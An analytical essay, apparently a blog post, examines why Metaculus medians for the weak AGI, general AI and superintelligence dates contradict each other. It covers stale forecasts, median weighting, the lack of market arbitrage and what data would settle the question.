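Suppose that in mid-2023 a user forecast weak AGI for January 2026, general AI for January 2029 and a gap of 40 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. These forecasts are consistent, since they put superintelligence in May 2029, four months after general AI. In 2025 the user reads about disappointing robots and moves the general AI date to January 2033, but leaves the gap forecast, which is on another page, at 40 months. The user's forecasts now imply that superintelligence will arrive almost four years before general AI, which the user never believed.

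Metaculus does little to get users to update old forecasts. It suggests sorting past forecasts by age and renewing the oldest, but users have to remember to do this. It also emails a reminder before withdrawing an old forecast, but by default the withdrawal comes only after almost 13 years on the gap question and 18 on the weak AGI question.

The community prediction gives newer forecasts more weight, so the median would still reflect newcomers even if most users never updated their forecasts. In November 2024 the gap question had 283 forecasters. If none of them had updated by July 2026, and the 74 people who came later had all kept their forecasts, the 283 old forecasts would together have had about 11% of the weight.

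The median can still stay near an old value after new forecasts replace the ones behind it, because newcomers to the gap question see the current median before answering. Metaculus hides the community prediction on new questions for a while because the first forecasts might bias later ones, and it notes that a user could get decent scores just by copying the prediction. Someone with no firm view on the length of a takeoff might well enter something close to the median. That would make the median slow to change even if every forecast were recent, so it is a better version of the staleness explanation than users forgetting to update their forecasts.

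### Did the gap median lag?

If old forecasts caused the mismatch, the gap median at any time should be close to the implied gap at some earlier time, when the forecasts were still consistent. But the gap median was about 26 months in January 2024, and the implied gap was at least 38 months in every reading that includes both date forecasts. The implied gap may have fallen to about 30 months late in 2024, but that was too late to explain the January median.

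The 2022 difference, the widest on record, is also hard to attribute to old forecasts, because the gap question was only seven months old at the time.

The general AI date moved more than three years later between February and late October 2025, so that year is the best test of whether old forecasts explain the difference. The gap median fell by a year between November 2024 and July 2025, whereas on a neglected question it would have stayed the same and then perhaps risen slowly. Over those months 37 people joined, about twice as many as needed to move the median substantially under the square-root rule. By the end of October the median had risen by about three months, the only change that year that looks like a delayed response to the general AI date.

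A Metaculus page from around September 2024 shows a median of 48 months on the gap question, the highest reading available. The median had nearly doubled since the start of 2024, and by July 2025 it had fallen by more than a third. One would expect swings like these if a couple of dozen people determine the median and the members of that group keep changing.

A lag is more plausible for the summer of 2026. Forecasters brought the general AI date forward by 27 months in five weeks, while the gap question had been gaining fewer than three forecasters a month. Unless its existing forecasters updated their forecasts, its July median mostly reflects opinions from before forecasters changed their minds about general AI.

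But if that news pointed to faster progress all round, forecasters on the gap question would shorten their answers once they caught up with it, and the gap median would fall further below the implied gap. In that case, a lag in July 2026 would have made the two figures look closer than they were.

### Why nobody closes the difference

On a prediction market, traders could profit from a contradiction like this. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if general AI arrives by the end of 2030 trades at 45 cents, and one that pays $1 if superintelligence arrives by then trades at 55 cents. Under the written definitions, superintelligence practically requires general AI. A trader could buy the general AI contract for 45 cents and bet against superintelligence for another 45. If both arrive, the first bet pays $1; if neither does, the second pays $1; if only general AI arrives, both pay. The trader spends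 90 cents and gets back at least $1, so people would keep making this trade until the prices were in the right order.

The commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* who compared the site with a market had this sort of trade in mind. But a Metaculus user who notices the contradiction can only change their own forecasts. The newest forecast has about 3% of the weight on the gap question and about 1% on the general AI question.

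Confident users also can't give their forecasts more weight. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that you "can't size your bets", so someone bluffing counts as much as an expert. The complainer was sure that the site overestimated the chance of the cryptocurrency Tether collapsing in 2021, but couldn't bet heavily against it. The same rule protects the forecast from people who are confident and wrong. If someone enters an absurdly high number and would gladly bet heavily on it, a median with one vote per user barely moves.

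Metaculus doesn't reward consistency either, since it scores each question separately, even within a question group. It also averages scores over a question's scheduled life, so a user who improved their gap forecast by 20 points in July 2026 would gain only about half a point if the question resolved in January 2030.

A market might not have done much better over this horizon. The trade above earns at least 11%, but the trader may have to wait until the end of 2030 to collect it. From July 2026, that is about 2.4% a year, which is less than some savings accounts pay. Traders using real money would probably have removed the three-year contradiction of 2025, but perhaps not the ten-month one.

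This explains why a mismatch lasts, but not why the gap median is lower in every full reading. Neglect alone should produce errors in both directions.

### Does the contradiction discredit the forecasts?

In April 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus after its median date for general AI moved up by five years in response to evidence that hadn't changed his own view at all. When the median later moved up again, he claimed to have predicted it, because his joke had implied that the forecasters would have to keep updating.

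The LessWrong user artifex replied that anyone could have predicted this. The median was so volatile that artifex gave an 80% chance to a five-year shortening within three years and an 85% chance to a five-year lengthening, and both happened within months.

artifex readily granted that Metaculus is full of "glaring inconsistencies". One of the examples was a question with a stronger definition of AI that had an earlier median than a question with a weaker one, which is the same fault as putting superintelligence before general AI. Another was a median that implied a 4% chance that AGI had already been developed. Metaculus users know about these things, artifex argued, and could easily fix most of them. They don't because almost all of them are unpaid volunteers. Only 601 people then had more than 1,000 points, a total that one user had reached by forecasting on just six questions. The site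 had thousands of questions, each with a page of text to read and forecasts to keep current, and its most active users burned out.

On this view, a critic who spots a contradiction is right to think less of Metaculus but has no grounds for claiming to be a better forecaster. To show greater skill, the critic should win a tournament with prize money.

Other people think the contradictions are a reason to disregard the numbers. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the 11-year gap between weak and general AI, one participant said that nobody had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no track record. Honest forecasters can still produce noise. Another participant replied that they would switch to a better source if they had one, but that on a topic they knew little about, they would still trust Metaculus more than a newspaper column.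 They added that some people had anticipated the progress of language models in 2018 and 2019, so the subject can't be completely unpredictable.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since artifex also concedes that contradictions should lower one's trust. artifex is right that finding a flaw in an average is much easier than beating the average. The claim that users could easily fix the flaws is weaker, because each user can fix only their own forecasts, and closing the difference would have taken dozens of people acting together. Forum users had pointed out the difference by early 2023, and it was still there more than three years later.

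The contradiction puts a rough limit on the precision of these forecasts. The two ways of estimating the same quantity differed by three years in one year and by ten months in the next, so a change of a few months in either number doesn't mean much.

### The oracle question as a check

The older Metaculus question about a superintelligent *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions and doesn't act in the world by itself, can be compared more directly with the gap question than the date questions can. Both count months from weak AGI, so there is no need to subtract one median from another.

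| Reading | Oracle, months | Gap question, months |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2024 | 20.8 | 48 |
| November 2024 | 19.7 (4.47 to 119) | 42.2 (12.1 to 142) |
| February 2025 | 19.1 (4.99 to 97.8) | – |
| Late October 2025 | 22.4 (5.02 to 159) | 32.8 (9.46 to 135) |

An AI that matches the best humans at every task could also answer questions as well as they can, so the oracle should come first or at the same time. The medians fit this order, with the oracle's at least ten months shorter in every reading.

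In November 2024 the upper quartile was lower for the oracle than for superintelligent AI, as it should be, but by late October 2025 the order had reversed. Forecasters then gave a one in four chance that the oracle would take longer than 159 months, while those on Anthony's page gave the same chance that superintelligent AI would take longer than 135 months. Together, these forecasts imply that the easier milestone is more likely to be very late.

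The way Metaculus combines forecasts can't cause this reversal by itself. If the same people answered both questions with the same weights, and each thought the oracle at least as likely as superintelligent AI to have arrived by any given month, the combined curves would be in the same order. This holds whether the site takes the median or the average of the individual curves. A reversal therefore means that the two crowds differ, that their weights differ, or that some individuals contradict themselves. It could be legitimate only if forecasters took "oracle" to exclude a system that also acts, because then a superintelligent AI might arrive without any oracle.

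The small number of forecasters is the most likely cause. Only seven people joined the oracle question between February 2025 and late October, raising the total from 233 to 240, while its upper quartile rose by 61 months. Those seven had about a fifth of the weight if their forecasts were the newest.

The oracle question is also more likely to have been affected by old forecasts. It had 231 forecasters in November 2024, and if none of them had updated by October 2025, forecasts at least eleven months old made up to 73% of its weight, compared with at most 23% on the gap question. This may be why the oracle median stayed near 20 months while the gap median fell by nine months. If so, an up-to-date oracle median would have been shorter, and the difference between the two medians in October 2025 would have been more than ten months.

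The check therefore supports the idea that forecasts on separate questions with few forecasters become inconsistent with each other, at least away from their medians. Two questions with nearly the same wording, format and starting point had upper quartiles reversed by 24 months. The gap and date questions differ in all three respects, so a ten-month reversal of their medians doesn't need a special explanation.

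### What data would settle it

Metaculus has the data to test this. Its API returns each question's criteria and aggregate forecasts, and a guide on skills.sh describes a command that lets logged-in users download a question's data as spreadsheet files. Researchers can also ask Metaculus for data that isn't public. They would need the time of each forecast and a code for each forecaster that stays the same across questions.

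The effect of old forecasts is easier to test than the effect of different forecasters, because it doesn't require matching users. Someone could recalculate all three medians using only forecasts made in the past six months and see whether the difference shrinks. Judging by the weights, the gap median would probably hardly change.

To measure the effect of different crowds, a researcher could compare forecasts from people who answered all three questions within, say, the same month. If their combined forecasts put general AI before superintelligence, the mismatch comes from mixing crowds. If they still put superintelligence first, the researcher could check whether any plausible relationship between the time until weak AGI and the time from weak AGI to superintelligence would reconcile each person's curves. Where one does, that person's forecasts are consistent and the mismatch comes from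 combining medians. The remaining forecasters have probably read "superintelligent" as not requiring a body.

Metaculus could also put the three questions in a question group. Reaffirming one forecast in a group renews all of a user's forecasts in it, so each user's forecasts would at least be the same age.
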